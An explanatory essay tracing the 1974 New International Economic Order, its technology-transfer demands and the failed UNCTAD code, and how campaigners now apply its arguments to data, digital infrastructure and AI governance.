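# The 1974 New International Economic Order as a model for sharing digital technology and AI

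## What developing countries asked for in 1974

The New International Economic Order (NIEO) was a programme for changing economic relations between rich and poor countries. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 May 1974 in two resolutions, a Declaration of principles (resolution 3201) and a longer Programme of Action (resolution 3202). Developing countries wanted better prices for their exports, control of their own mines and oilfields, rules for foreign companies and access to technology. Governments carried out little of it. Interest has revived because campaigners and scholars, some of whom explicitly cite 1974, now make similar demands about data, compute (the chips and data centres that AI models need) and the income from AI.

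### A new majority

Developing countries could pass such a programme because there were now so many of them. The UN had 51 member states at its founding, 76 in 1955 and 110 by 1962, according to a 2015 essay by Nils Gilman included in *The New International Economic Order*, a reading packet from the Seattle branch of the Democratic Socialists of America. By 1962 developing countries, many of them recent colonies, were a large majority. The General Assembly was the obvious place for them to press a case against rich countries, because each state has one vote there. Votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are roughly proportional to financial contributions, and five powers hold vetoes in the Security Council.

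In 1964 the UN founded UNCTAD, its trade and development body, with the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch as first secretary-general. At its opening conference the developing countries formed the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc through which they still negotiate at the UN. Much of the NIEO took shape in UNCTAD's meetings over the following decade. The two sides in those meetings are now usually called the Global North (the industrialised countries) and the Global South (the developing countries).

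Developing countries complained that independence had not changed the economic rules. The UN General Assembly stated in its *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974) that they had 70 per cent of the world's people and 30 per cent of its income, under a system that dated from a time when most of them were not yet states. That same year Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, argued that within the existing structures poor nations "must remain poor, and get relatively poorer, whatever we do", a statement quoted at the start of the essay *Legal Aspects of the New International Economic Order*.

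None of this was new in 1974, but more now seemed possible, which Gilman attributes to two shocks. The Bretton Woods system, which had fixed exchange rates between the main currencies since the 1940s, collapsed between about 1968 and 1973, showing that arrangements that had looked permanent could end within a few years. Then in late 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, raised the price of oil and kept it high. Sellers of a raw material had acted together against the industrial countries without military or financial retaliation. This encouraged even some governments that could barely afford the new oil price, though tension between oil exporters and importers would later weaken the South's unity. Algeria's president, Houari Boumediène, asked for a special session of the Assembly on raw materials and development, which opened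 on 9 April 1974.

### Coffee and tractors

Nyerere's "whatever we do" had an economic theory behind it. Around 1950 Prebisch and Hans Singer, a German-born British economist, each argued that the terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports) tend to worsen over time for countries that sell raw materials and buy manufactures. One reason is that demand for raw materials lags as people grow richer and spend a smaller share of their income on food, and as factories find synthetic substitutes for rubber or cotton. The other is that manufacturers with few rivals and workers with strong unions can keep the gains from higher productivity as profits and wages, while competition among thousands of coffee growers passes their gains on to buyers as lower prices.

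Suppose, for example, that coffee sells for $1,000 a tonne and a tractor costs $10,000, so ten tonnes of coffee buy one tractor. Twenty years later, coffee sells for $1,200 a tonne and a tractor costs $18,000. Although the price of coffee has risen, the exporter now needs fifteen tonnes to buy a tractor, so its terms of trade have fallen by a third.

Economists have argued about the Prebisch-Singer thesis ever since. The measured trend depends heavily on the choice of commodities and starting year. The later tractor is also probably a better tractor, which a simple price comparison doesn't reflect. For the NIEO, the policy conclusions mattered more than the statistics. According to Gilman, these were that governments had to manage trade to stop the slide, and that the North had to supply capital, technology and expertise so that the South could build its own industries.

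### The main demands

The first demand was control of natural resources. The Assembly affirmed every state's "full permanent sovereignty" over its resources and economic activities, including a right to nationalise foreign-owned property. The dispute was over compensation. In 1962 the Assembly had agreed, in resolution 1803, that a nationalising state owes compensation in accordance with both national and international law. The 1974 text omits this duty. Large sums depended on the omission, because a government bound only by its own law could take over a mine and set the value itself.

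Developing countries wanted producers' associations to do for other commodities what OPEC had done for oil. In the UN General Assembly's *Programme of Action on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order*, member states promised to help such associations and their joint marketing. They also called for buffer stocks, which buy a commodity when its price is low and sell it when the price is high, and for an end to new investment in synthetics wherever natural materials could meet demand. Their most ambitious proposal was a "link" between the prices of the South's exports and those of its imports. Under a full link, the coffee in the invented example would have risen by 80 per cent along with the tractor, to $1,800 a tonne, with coffee drinkers paying the extra $600. Ten tonnes would still have bought one tractor.

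The Assembly wanted an international code of conduct for transnational corporations. The code was meant to keep companies out of their host countries' politics, regulate the profits they sent home, encourage them to reinvest locally and make old contracts easier to reopen. Many of those contracts dated from colonial rule. The Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui, whom Gilman calls the programme's most important legal theorist, argued that new states did not have to honour commitments that earlier regimes had made for them.

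The South asked for trade preferences without reciprocity, meaning that rich countries would cut tariffs on Southern goods without expecting equal cuts in return. Such a scheme already existed, and the South wanted to widen it, particularly for farm products and raw materials. It also asked rich countries to consider returning the customs duties they collected on Southern exports.

The programme's wording on debt is milder than its reputation suggests. The UN General Assembly recommended renegotiating debts "on a case-by-case basis", which could lead to cancellation, a moratorium, rescheduling or subsidised interest. It asked creditors to seriously consider cancelling debts outright only for the countries hit hardest by the crisis. It also asked for developing countries to have a larger say at the IMF and the World Bank.

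### The technology section

The fourth section of the Programme of Action is devoted to technology transfer, the passing of designs, know-how and the right to use them from those who hold a technology to those who lack it. Later demands about data and AI resemble this section more than any other. It has only five clauses, introduced by the phrase "All efforts should be made".

- Clause (a) is a call for an international code of conduct for technology transfer, one that suits conditions in developing countries. Such a code would limit what a foreign supplier could write into a contract with a local buyer. UNCTAD was already at work on one, and the talks would drag on into the 1980s.
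- Clause (b) covers access to modern technology "on improved terms", and its adaptation to local economic, social and ecological conditions. Gilman's summary of the demand as "no-strings-attached technology transfers" is stronger than this. The Assembly asked for a better bargain, which is some way short of a gift.
- Clause (c) concerns the ability to invent. Developed countries were to expand "significantly" their help with research and development and with the creation of "suitable indigenous technology". A country that only licenses foreign designs remains a customer, however good the terms.
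- Clause (d) is about commercial practice, which was to adapt to developing countries' needs, and about preventing "abuse of the rights of sellers". A typical complaint of the time concerned licences that forced the buyer to purchase parts from the licensor, or that forbade the buyer to export. The clause leaves the rights themselves, patents included, where they were.
- Clause (e) is narrower, a call for joint research on finding, using and conserving natural resources and on all sources of energy.

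A closing sentence adds that the least developed and landlocked countries have special needs. The section contains no sum of money, no deadline and no named party with a duty to act. The drafters were more exact in the emergency programme at the end of the same resolution, where they asked donors to announce contributions by 15 June 1974 and set 1 January 1975 as the latest date for a relief fund to start work.

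Northern governments raised few objections to the technology clauses. The UN General Assembly's *2229th Plenary Meeting* (1974) records that France's delegate would have preferred the word "directives" to "code of conduct", and that Belgium's wanted the work coordinated with UNCTAD's. The American delegate, John Scali, did not mention the technology section, though he warned that his list of objections was incomplete.

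### Adoption without a vote

The General Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote on the evening of 1 May. Its president, Leopoldo Benites of Ecuador, asked whether anyone objected, heard no objection and declared them adopted. At the UN, this means only that no delegation asked for a vote. Delegates had agreed to hold their statements until after the adoption, and many reservations followed.

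Scali denied that the word "consensus" applied. He said the United States had kept quiet because a last-second objection would only have deepened the divisions, but that "the steamroller is not the vehicle" for solving complex problems. He rejected the text on nationalisation because it did not mention compensation under international law, and he would not accept producers' associations as a means of development. West Germany's delegate did not object to the associations themselves but feared that fixed price relationships would suspend the market mechanism. Speaking for the European Economic Community, he also ruled out any automatic transfer of customs revenue. Canada would have abstained on the Programme of Action if there had been a separate vote on it. South Africa, then under apartheid, dissociated itself from both texts.

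Northern countries differed in their responses, however. Finland gave the Declaration its unreserved support. Sweden called the session a milestone and backed the aim of fairer prices, but doubted that a specific price link could work in practice. France's delegate, Louis de Guiringaud, praised the developing countries for not using their automatic majority. He also identified the South's central difficulty when he said, according to the UN General Assembly's record, that the structures of world trade "cannot be changed by simple votes".

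De Guiringaud was right about the law. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can bind its members on the organisation's own business, such as the budget, but can only make recommendations on nearly everything else. A resolution may still gain legal weight if states treat it as stating rules they already accept as law. Gilman describes how the NIEO's supporters hoped to use the Assembly's majority to create new international law. Reservations make that harder because they are evidence that the states making them do not accept the rule. Scali told the Assembly that the governing law on nationalisation "cannot be, and is not, prejudiced" by the resolution.

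### The Charter of December 1974

In 1972 Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, had proposed a charter that would take economic co-operation "out of the realm of good will" and put it into law. The UN General Assembly passed the resulting *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* on 12 December 1974. It addresses many of the same issues as the May resolutions, framing them as rights and duties. Article 2 allows a state to nationalise foreign property, for which it "should" pay appropriate compensation. Disputes go to that state's own courts under its own law unless all the states concerned agree otherwise. Article 5 gives commodity producers a right to form associations, and other states a duty not to obstruct them.

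Article 13 of the UN General Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* (1974) covers technology. Every state has a "right to benefit from the advances and developments in science and technology", and all states should make access easier for developing countries. The article also requires proper regard for the interests of those who hold and supply technology, which probably explains why it met so little opposition. The committee report on the Charter lists eighteen sets of Northern amendments, none of them to article 13. They include proposals to delete the articles on producers' associations, on preferential treatment for developing countries in economic co-operation generally, and on the relation between export and import prices.

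The same report shows how the Charter became less legally ambitious. In the South's draft, one fundamental purpose was to "codify and develop rules" for the new order, and the Assembly was to adopt the text as a first step in codification, meaning the systematic writing down of binding rules. Northern governments proposed wording without either phrase, and the final version omits both, mentioning codification only in a reference to an earlier resolution. Despite its name, the Charter was an Assembly resolution, no more binding than the two from May.

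This time the Assembly voted, with 120 in favour, 6 against and 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany were among the six, while France, Italy, Japan and Canada abstained. According to Hansard (1975), when the minister David Ennals was asked in Parliament for Britain's reasons, he replied that the government could endorse much of the Charter but that a substantial proportion of it was unacceptable. China voted in favour, but its delegate warned, in the record of the UN General Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974), that the Charter would still be "only a text on paper" after it was adopted. Most of the large economies whose markets, capital and technology the South was asking for had voted against it or abstained.

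## Why the programme stalled, 1975 to the early 1990s

Developing countries needed the North's consent to turn the 1974 resolutions into working agreements. Northern governments agreed to discuss nearly everything but conceded little. By 1982 the South had lost much of its bargaining power because of debt, although talks on parts of the programme dragged on into the 1990s.

### Delay, division and debt

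The South first added a numerical target to the programme. In March 1975 UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, held a conference in Lima, where governments resolved that developing countries should account for at least 25 per cent of world industrial production by 2000. Their share at the time was below 7 per cent, according to UNIDO's *Lima Declaration and Plan of Action on Industrial Development and Cooperation* (1975). Delegates adopted the declaration by 82 votes to 1, with seven abstentions; the United States cast the only vote against.

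Nils Gilman's essay in the Seattle DSA packet gives the same two percentages for a G77 meeting in Algiers a month earlier, but describes them as shares of the world economy, whereas the Lima target was for industry alone. The starting figure can't be right for the whole economy, because the General Assembly had put developing countries' share of world income at 30 per cent the year before.

Delegates at Lima also urged developing countries to negotiate jointly and form more producers' associations. Adom Getachew, in a 2019 essay on Jamaica in the same Seattle DSA packet, writes that Western statesmen feared more embargoes like OPEC's, so they were conciliatory in public and critical in private. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, is the best-known example. According to *The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization*, he and other American officials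 expected open opposition to leave them isolated at the UN, so they expressed sympathy with the programme's general aims while working to divide the Southern coalition and block the provisions they most disliked.

The most common Northern response to the programme, in Gilman's account, was to play for time and exploit differences within the G77. Some Northern politicians disagreed with this approach. William Simon and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, both senior American officials, preferred to fight the programme openly. Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, led a commission that spent two years discussing it and published a sympathetic report.

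The agreed text of a United Nations resolution of September 1975, for example, states that "note has been taken of the various proposals" for stabilising the export earnings of developing countries. One of those proposals was an American plan for a "development security facility", which would lend to countries whose export income fell. Such a loan would help a coffee exporter through a bad year but would not affect the long-run price of coffee, which was what the South had complained about.

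The interests of Southern countries were also diverging. Higher oil prices hurt the countries that imported oil, while the exporters, suddenly rich, had less reason to want global redistribution. In Algiers the oil producers had offered financial aid for the programme, but only if the West "did its part".

Jamaica was among the first to run out of money. Its prime minister, Michael Manley, was a leading advocate of the NIEO and had begun an ambitious programme of land reform, health care and education. Falling commodity prices and expensive oil left the country short of foreign currency, and in 1977 Manley accepted an IMF programme. Getachew reports that it required a 30 per cent devaluation, large cuts in public spending and the sale of state assets. By then Nyerere and others had concluded that the North would make no major concessions. Boumediène, the NIEO's most forceful leader, died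 in 1978.

In 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, raised interest rates sharply to bring down American inflation. Many developing countries had borrowed from banks at floating rates, so their interest payments rose too. A government that owed $10 billion would see its annual interest rise from $800 million to $1.6 billion if its rate went from 8 to 16 per cent. The recession that followed also reduced demand for the exports that earned the dollars needed for these payments.

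Politics in the North moved against the programme with the elections of Margaret Thatcher in 1979 and Ronald Reagan in 1980. At a summit in Cancún in October 1981, Reagan made clear that the United States would no longer discuss changes to how the world economy was governed. Mexico defaulted on its debt the following year, and the crisis spread across Latin America. The IMF and the World Bank lent to indebted governments on condition of structural adjustment, which typically meant spending cuts, privatisation and fewer controls on trade and investment. Industry suffered badly. The article *UNIDO industry at centre stage* describes factories decaying because their owners had no foreign currency for spare parts, and skilled workers emigrating or drifting into other jobs.

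### The technology transfer code

The talks on a code of conduct for technology transfer outlasted most of the programme and are unusually well documented. Several developing countries had already begun to regulate licensing contracts because they thought local buyers were too weak to refuse harmful terms. These countries wanted common international standards.

Five experts from North and South recalled in UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988) that the talks made significant progress between 1976 and 1980. Governments agreed on a number of important issues, first in a preparatory group and from 1978 in a full UN conference. After 1980 the talks slowed considerably. Much of the agreed wording in UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1985), the version under negotiation when the talks broke down, therefore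 probably dates from 1980 or earlier.

That draft has nine chapters. Under the third, governments could screen and register technology contracts, regulate payments abroad and set rules on local components. The fifth covers dealings between buyer and supplier. For example, a supplier should disclose known safety risks and guarantee that the technology will work for the agreed purpose if the buyer follows instructions. Under the sixth, on special treatment for developing countries, rich governments should give "the freest and fullest possible access" to technology whose transfer does not depend on private decisions. For other technology, they need only make access easier "to the extent practicable". Companies owned most industrial technology, so this weaker provision would have applied to most of it.

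The fourth chapter was the centre of the code. It lists fourteen practices for suppliers to avoid, such as making buyers hand over their own improvements to a design, restricting their research, forcing them to buy unwanted goods, or charging for patents that had expired. Negotiators largely agreed on the list but not on its wording. Northern governments wanted to insert "unreasonably" or "unduly" in many places, and each insertion would have given suppliers a defence.

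The G77 had also wanted the code to be legally binding, while Northern governments had wanted voluntary guidelines. By 1985 the North had got most of what it wanted. Nearly all the provisions addressed to companies and governments used "should", though the statement of objectives still gave "shall" and "should" as alternatives where it dealt with restrictive practices. The body overseeing the code could not "act like a tribunal" or pass judgement on a particular deal.

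A harder problem was deciding whether a practice was wrong. Northern governments favoured a competition test, drawn from their antitrust laws, under which a restriction is objectionable if it significantly reduces competition and goes beyond what the licensor needs to protect its rights. The G77 favoured a development test, under which a restriction is objectionable if it harms the recipient country's development. Suppose a firm in Nairobi licenses a pump design on condition that it sells only in Kenya. If plenty of other companies sell pumps in the neighbouring countries, the condition might well pass the competition test but could still fail the development test, because Kenya loses the export income.

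The choice of test also affected whether the code would apply inside multinational companies. A parent company and its subsidiary do not normally compete with each other, so a competition test gives little reason to object to the parent's demands. The G77 could hardly accept that exemption, because foreign companies brought in much of their technology through subsidiaries.

The talks broke down over this point at four in the morning on 1 June 1985. In *United Nations*, the journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan (1985) reported from Geneva that negotiators had worked through two nights on a compromise. It would have allowed the listed practices between related companies if they complied with the receiving country's national laws and declared development policies. The industrial countries refused. G77 sources told Raghavan that the hard-liners were Britain, the United States and the Netherlands.

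That is one side's account. The Netherlands is a surprising name on the list, since Gilman counts it among the last Northern countries to express sympathy for the NIEO, but it was also home to Philips and, jointly with Britain, to Shell and Unilever. A government could support the programme in general and still object to a rule that would cover its own multinationals.

When the five experts met in 1987, they observed that heavy debts and low investment were pushing developing countries to attract foreign companies instead of controlling them. Some had relaxed limits on the profits companies could send home. The experts still thought a code was worth having. They advised governments to settle for a competition test and leave each country free to apply a development test under its own law, but no agreement followed.

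In UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995), the organisation's secretary-general recommended that governments either formally suspend the talks or close them and publish the results. By then TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property, had settled the main dispute. It allows states to act against licensing practices that have an "adverse effect on competition". UNCTAD called these the first rules on restrictive licensing in a binding international instrument. The South had at last obtained binding rules, but they used the competition test favoured by the North and were a small part of a treaty meant mainly to strengthen the rights of technology owners.

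The proposed code on transnational corporations had a similar history. A UN commission worked on it from the late 1970s, and governments gave up in 1992. The South wanted to regulate how companies behaved, but Northern governments insisted that the code also cover how host countries treated companies. This revived the 1974 quarrel over nationalisation and international law. By then, many developing countries were signing bilateral investment treaties, which gave foreign investors legal protection and placed few duties on them.

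### Explanations for the failure

By the early 1980s most mainstream analysts in the English-speaking world thought that the NIEO had never had a chance. They argued that commodity cartels tend to collapse because every member gains from a high price but gains more by quietly selling above its quota. They also thought Southern unity was bound to break down because the countries' economies were so different.

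The argument about cartels is persuasive for commodities. Oil was a poor model for the others because a handful of exporters controlled much of the supply and buyers could not quickly do without it. People can drink less coffee, and a high price encourages farmers elsewhere to plant more. Gilman adds that industrial economies ran on oil, so their governments were always going to treat it as a special case. But weak cartels do not explain why the technology code failed, because the code did not need a cartel. The G77 was still negotiating as a bloc in June 1985, eleven years after the Declaration.

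Gilman denies that failure was inevitable and attributes it to "a deliberate and concerted strategy" by Northern leaders, made worse by the South's own choices. Kissinger's diplomacy, Reagan's position at Cancún and the refusal to compromise on the technology code all support him. The debt crisis fits his account less well. Volcker was trying to control American inflation, and Jamaica was already dependent on the IMF two years before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Northern governments and lenders took advantage of the crisis through the conditions they attached to loans, but that doesn't mean they planned it.

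The G77 may also have bargained badly. It pursued a very broad set of demands, which Gilman compares to a political brand covering several loosely compatible agendas, and its members had not agreed which mattered most. It was strongest in the years just after the oil shock. In December 1980 the General Assembly adopted a voluntary set of rules on restrictive business practices, negotiated at UNCTAD and based on competition, so the G77 might have been able to get a technology code on similar terms at about that time. The value of such a code is doubtful, because a voluntary code that exempted subsidiaries would have left most suppliers free to carry on as before.

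Better tactics could probably have won the South a few more agreements of this sort, but they would not have changed the basic imbalance. The North owned the technology and capital the South wanted. The South's main threat was to withhold commodities, and only the oil exporters could carry it out.

### The objection about elites

Some critics opposed the programme in principle, arguing that it would move money "from the poor in rich countries to the rich in poor countries", as the slogan went. The NIEO's supporters measured inequality between states and insisted on each state's absolute sovereignty, so they had no way to ensure that a government shared its gains with its citizens. In the Lima Declaration they affirmed that peoples should share in the benefits of industry, but they left each government to arrange this.

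Venezuela's experience partly supported the critics. In an essay in the Seattle DSA packet, Greg Grandin writes that the price of its oil rose from $2.93 to $14.06 a barrel in the early 1970s, and the state's oil revenue from about $1.4 billion to $9 billion. Its president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, nationalised the industry and called at the UN for a new economic order. Oil money had paid for housing and public services in provincial towns, but slums still surrounded the capital. The oil money had also pushed up the currency, which made imports cheaper than local food and manufactures, and farmers abandoned their land.

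Defenders replied that poor countries could not reform their way out of an unfair system. *Legal Aspects of the New International Economic Order* opens with Nyerere's statement that the NIEO meant poor nations "must be enabled to develop themselves according to their own interests". He also called the developing countries a "trade union of the poor", and a union bargains over wages without asking how its members will spend them. Jamaica best supports this view. Manley's government was trying to redistribute at home when a shortage of foreign currency forced it to cut back. Together, the two countries suggest that more export income can make redistribution affordable, but that a government may still fail to carry it out.

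### What the South gained

Governments did carry out a few of the proposals. The most visible result was the Common Fund for Commodities, which the South had wanted so that it could finance buffer stocks. In 1980 governments agreed to create a much smaller fund than UNCTAD's staff had proposed, and the agreement came into force only in 1989. By then the tin agreement's buffer stock had run out of money and the coffee quotas were collapsing, so there was little left to finance. The Fund has mostly supported modest projects for commodity producers.

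Trade preferences were another partial success. According to Getachew, developing countries won lower tariffs on some goods, without having to reciprocate, through an addition to the GATT, the main trade agreement of the time. That addition dates from 1965, so it can't have resulted from the 1974 resolutions. In 1979 GATT members gave preferences a permanent legal basis, but each rich country still decided how much to offer.

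The largest change has been in shares of the world economy. Gilman writes that the advanced economies produced 80 per cent of world output at the time of the Declaration and 57 per cent by 2009. For 2025, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts them at 39.4 per cent and emerging and developing economies at 60.1 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the IMF adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises their share, and Gilman does not state whether his figures do. The groups have also changed, as South Korea and Singapore now count as advanced and Russia as emerging. Even so, the shift is too large to be explained by differences in method alone.

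The Lima target looks less fanciful in hindsight than it did in the debt crisis. Developing countries' share of world manufacturing had risen only from 8.1 per cent in 1963 to 11 per cent in 1982, according to *UNIDO industry at centre stage*. The blog post *The industrialization gap in LICs and LMICs* (2024) puts high-income countries' share at 75 per cent by 2000. The remaining quarter roughly matches the target, though it includes Russia and much of eastern Europe. China alone now accounts for about 28 per cent, according to World Bank data cited by Aris (2026) in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*.

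It is hard to credit the NIEO with this. Most of the growth came after governments had abandoned the programme, and the gains went largely to Asian countries that exported manufactures. The raw-material exporters whom the price proposals were meant to help gained much less. UNCTAD's *Sustainable industrialization* shows that manufacturing output per head in developing Asia and Oceania rose to 3.2 times its level of twenty years earlier, while Africa's rose by only 20 per cent. Sub-Saharan Africa has 14.9 per cent of the world's people and, on the IMF's figures, 3.6 per cent of world output. A chart by Voronoi (2025), also based on IMF data, shows that the developing countries' share, excluding China, stayed roughly steady over three decades.

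China pursued one of the programme's aims through its own laws. In several industries it required foreign companies to form joint ventures with local firms, which gave those firms a chance to learn the technology. When the code talks collapsed in 1985, one participant told Raghavan that each country would now have to take its own measures towards transnational corporations. This was easier for China than for most of the G77, because foreign companies badly wanted to sell there.

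## How campaigners extended the programme to data and AI

Most campaigners who apply the NIEO's arguments to data and AI do not use its name. They mainly argue that the South supplies a raw material, this time data, while the North keeps the profits from processing it. Developing countries had tried once before to extend the programme beyond goods, in a long dispute over news.

### The information order

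In the 1970s four Western agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the foreign news that Southern newspapers printed. A reader in Lagos often learned about Kenya from a report written for readers in London or New York. In 1976 the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states outside the Cold War alliances, called for a New World Information and Communication Order to correct this. Supporters saw the new order as a companion to the NIEO.

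The main forum was UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation. A UNESCO commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride published *Many Voices, One World* in 1980. Its members recommended stronger Southern news agencies, cheaper telecommunications and a fairer division of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. They also rejected censorship. Western publishers and governments still attacked the project as a licence for state control of the press, with some reason. The Soviet Union had pressed for wording that made states responsible for what their media published, and many of the governments that supported the project censored their own newspapers.

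Northern governments again preferred aid to new rules. In 1980 UNESCO's members set up a programme to pay for media projects, but the voluntary contributions that funded it stayed small. The United States, which had provided a quarter of UNESCO's budget, left at the end of 1984, and Britain left a year later. Both also complained about how UNESCO was managed. In 1989 UNESCO effectively abandoned the information order when it adopted a new strategy based on the free flow of information.

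A similar dispute began over the internet. In a 2017 paper, *Developing Countries in the Emerging Global Digital Order*, Parminder Jeet Singh recalls that at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, developing countries asked for an equal role in governing the internet. In 2011 India proposed a UN committee on internet policy. Rich countries rejected it as a bid for government control, although the OECD, their own policy organisation, had a committee with a very similar mandate. India's proposed committee would also have supervised the internet's technical management. Within a year, India offered to drop that part, but its opponents did not change their minds.

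### Raw data and "digital intelligence"

Singh was then director of IT for Change, a research and campaign group in Bengaluru. He had written the paper for a talk to diplomats at the South Centre, a think tank in Geneva that belongs to developing countries. Third World Network, an advocacy group in Penang, published a shorter version in its magazine in the spring of 2017, with Richard Hill, a former UN telecommunications official, as co-author.

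In that version, *Digitalisation and the gig economy*, Singh and Hill use Uber as their main example. They argue that its chief asset is its knowledge of roads, traffic and commuters, rather than cars or drivers. Each ride adds to this knowledge, which improves the service and makes it harder for a local rival to catch up. They call this knowledge "digital intelligence" and prefer the term to AI because it also covers ordinary data analysis. They expected the same to happen in health, farming and education, with most of the winning companies based in the United States.

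This is close to Prebisch's account of trade, with data in place of the coffee and digital intelligence in place of the tractor. Singh and Hill make the comparison themselves, describing data as a raw material that companies collect "on extremely unfair terms", turn into something valuable in the North and sell back. But they say the comparison "holds only partially", because companies rarely sell the intelligence itself and instead use it to run services, which they rent out.

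Singh and Hill give two reasons why so few people had objected. Data is worthless to a country that can't process it, and users were getting search and translation free. They thought the real costs would come later, once companies had exhausted the profits from advertising and started charging for essentials. City planners, for example, might have to buy data about their own traffic.

Singh and Hill's main example now looks weaker, because in 2018 Uber sold its South-East Asian business to Grab, a regional competitor. The sale showed that local knowledge and local capital could sometimes beat an American platform outside China, which Singh and Hill had treated as the only exception.

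A more basic problem with the comparison to raw materials is that data can be copied. Kenya no longer has a tonne of coffee after exporting it, but if a taxi company sends its records of Nairobi's traffic to California, Nairobi can still use them, provided that someone makes the company hand over a copy. Unlike with coffee, a government could therefore recover much of the value by requiring companies to share data, without reducing what they have. Singh and Hill suggest something of this kind when they ask whether governments should enforce "data transparency".

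Copying also weakens the South's bargaining position. Coffee growers who form a cartel can stop the next shipment, but a country that cuts off its data can't take back the copies already abroad. Its threat to withhold data is serious only for data that companies have not yet collected or that soon goes out of date, such as live traffic reports. It is also hard to tell whether the terms of this trade are getting worse, since most data has no price and users receive services in exchange.

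The comparison works better as a description of market power. Millions of users who each accept a company's standard terms have little bargaining power, much like Prebisch's competing coffee growers, whether or not their data can be reused.

Sharing copies doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Bot Populi, a website on technology and social justice, gives the example of genetic sequences, which scientists deposit in open databases that anyone can search anonymously. The aim was open science, but only those with laboratories could make much money from the sequences, and drug companies have used the databases to develop and patent products. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement, lets countries demand a share of the benefits from their genetic resources, but they can't easily do so when a company has downloaded a sequence instead of obtaining the plant. In 2024 governments agreed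 that large companies using such data should pay into a common fund, though the payments are voluntary.

Singh and Hill were writing before large language models, which are trained largely on text from the public web, much of it in English. The UN Secretary-General has described a shortage of online training material in other languages, which makes it doubtful that the South's data is the main input to today's AI. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) nevertheless warns about countries depending on foreign AI systems "trained on their own national data". Both points may be true, since data from Ethiopia could be a tiny part of a model's training data and still include most of the Amharic text online.

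### The Global Digital Compact

At the UN talks on a Global Digital Compact, a statement of common principles on digital technology, IT for Change's representative asked delegates to build the Compact around the G77's vision of a "just, equitable and non-discriminatory international economic order" (*Input for Global Digital Compact*, 2023). The wording resembles the NIEO's title without the word "new". IT for Change wanted rich countries to meet their aid commitments for digital infrastructure, and it called for an overhaul of international tax and intellectual property rules. It also wanted data rights to go beyond privacy, so that communities could decide how others used their data and share in the proceeds.

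By the time governments were working on a fourth revision in 2024, campaigners were unhappy with the draft. Bot Populi published four "non-negotiables":

- public international finance for digital infrastructure, possibly from a tax on technology companies or financial transactions
- each state's freedom to set its own rules on data leaving the country
- firm commitments on labour, the environment and the right to benefit from science
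- clear criteria for deciding who takes part in future digital governance

On the first point, the website Bot Populi argued that private investment had already failed to deliver. In 2023, 5 per cent of the world's people had no mobile broadband coverage, and another 38 per cent were covered but did not use it, often because they could not afford to. Bot Populi also reported that small local organisations did better than Meta's 200-language translation model in Amharic, Tigrinya and Twi, but that investors lost interest in them once Meta had announced its model. This is an old argument for protecting young industries, and a fairly good one here, though a single case can't show how often investors respond this way.

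Governments adopted the Compact in September 2024. They left in the promise to help data "flow with trust" across borders, which campaigners had opposed, and did not recognise a general right to restrict such flows. But they asked a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance, whose agenda includes sharing the benefits of data. For AI, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary funding. Singh had wanted a permanent UN body that could draft norms and treaties. The new bodies give campaigners forums to keep pressing their demands, but the Compact is not binding and guarantees no money.

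### Building without consent

Progressive International, a network of left-wing parties, unions and movements, published a new Programme of Action under the NIEO's name in 2024, for the fiftieth anniversary of the original. It followed two years of discussions with scholars, diplomats and policymakers from more than 50 countries.

The technology chapter proposes that Southern governments pool money and researchers to develop medicines, green technology and AI through one or more joint organisations. They would also build digital infrastructure together, including data centres, because most countries could not afford it alone. The public would own this infrastructure, several governments would manage it, and the software would be open source where possible. Governments would share data such as anonymised health records for public research. The chapter also proposes a common system of professional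 qualifications, to discourage skilled people from emigrating, and a fund offering grants, loans and prizes for sustainable technologies.

The most confrontational proposal is for Southern countries to withdraw together from TRIPS and the Patent Cooperation Treaty. The Patent Cooperation Treaty lets an inventor seek patents in many countries through one application, so leaving it would make new foreign patents more laborious to obtain but wouldn't cancel existing ones. Leaving TRIPS would be far more drastic. World Trade Organization members must accept TRIPS as part of a package of agreements, so a country that left it would also have to leave the organisation and lose its guaranteed access to other members' markets. This risk is why the countries would leave together. In its section on investment disputes, Progressive International argues that a country withdrawing alone is easy to punish,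 whereas a group is better protected.

Even a successful withdrawal might not do much for AI. The least developed countries are exempt from most of TRIPS until 2034, but the exemption has not produced an AI industry there. These countries lack electricity, equipment and trained staff. The case for leaving the patent rules is also stronger for medicines, because drug companies depend more on patents than AI companies do. AI companies can keep their methods secret and own the computers that run their models. Progressive International proposes policies to discourage harmful trade secrets, but a Southern government has little power over trade secrets held in California.

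The clearest change from 1974 is in who is supposed to act. The original technology section mostly asked developed countries to share what they had. Progressive International addresses Southern governments and wants measures they can take "immediately, collectively, and unilaterally". It quotes a declaration from a 2023 conference in Havana that economic liberation "will not be granted, but must be seized". After the technology code failed in 1985, a plan that Northern governments can't veto has obvious appeal.

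The campaigners' programme does not break completely with the 1974 one, which also included cooperation among developing countries and producers' associations that did not require Northern approval. Progressive International revives the associations as "export clubs". It also revives buffer stocks and still hopes to encourage technology transfer from the North.

Progressive International's programme does not need Northern signatures, but it does need money, and the technology chapter does not estimate how much. The section on development banks acknowledges that other Southern countries would have to contribute a great deal. The Southern states best able to pay, such as China and the Gulf monarchies, can already build or buy AI. They would need a political reason to share it, much as the oil exporters did in the 1970s.

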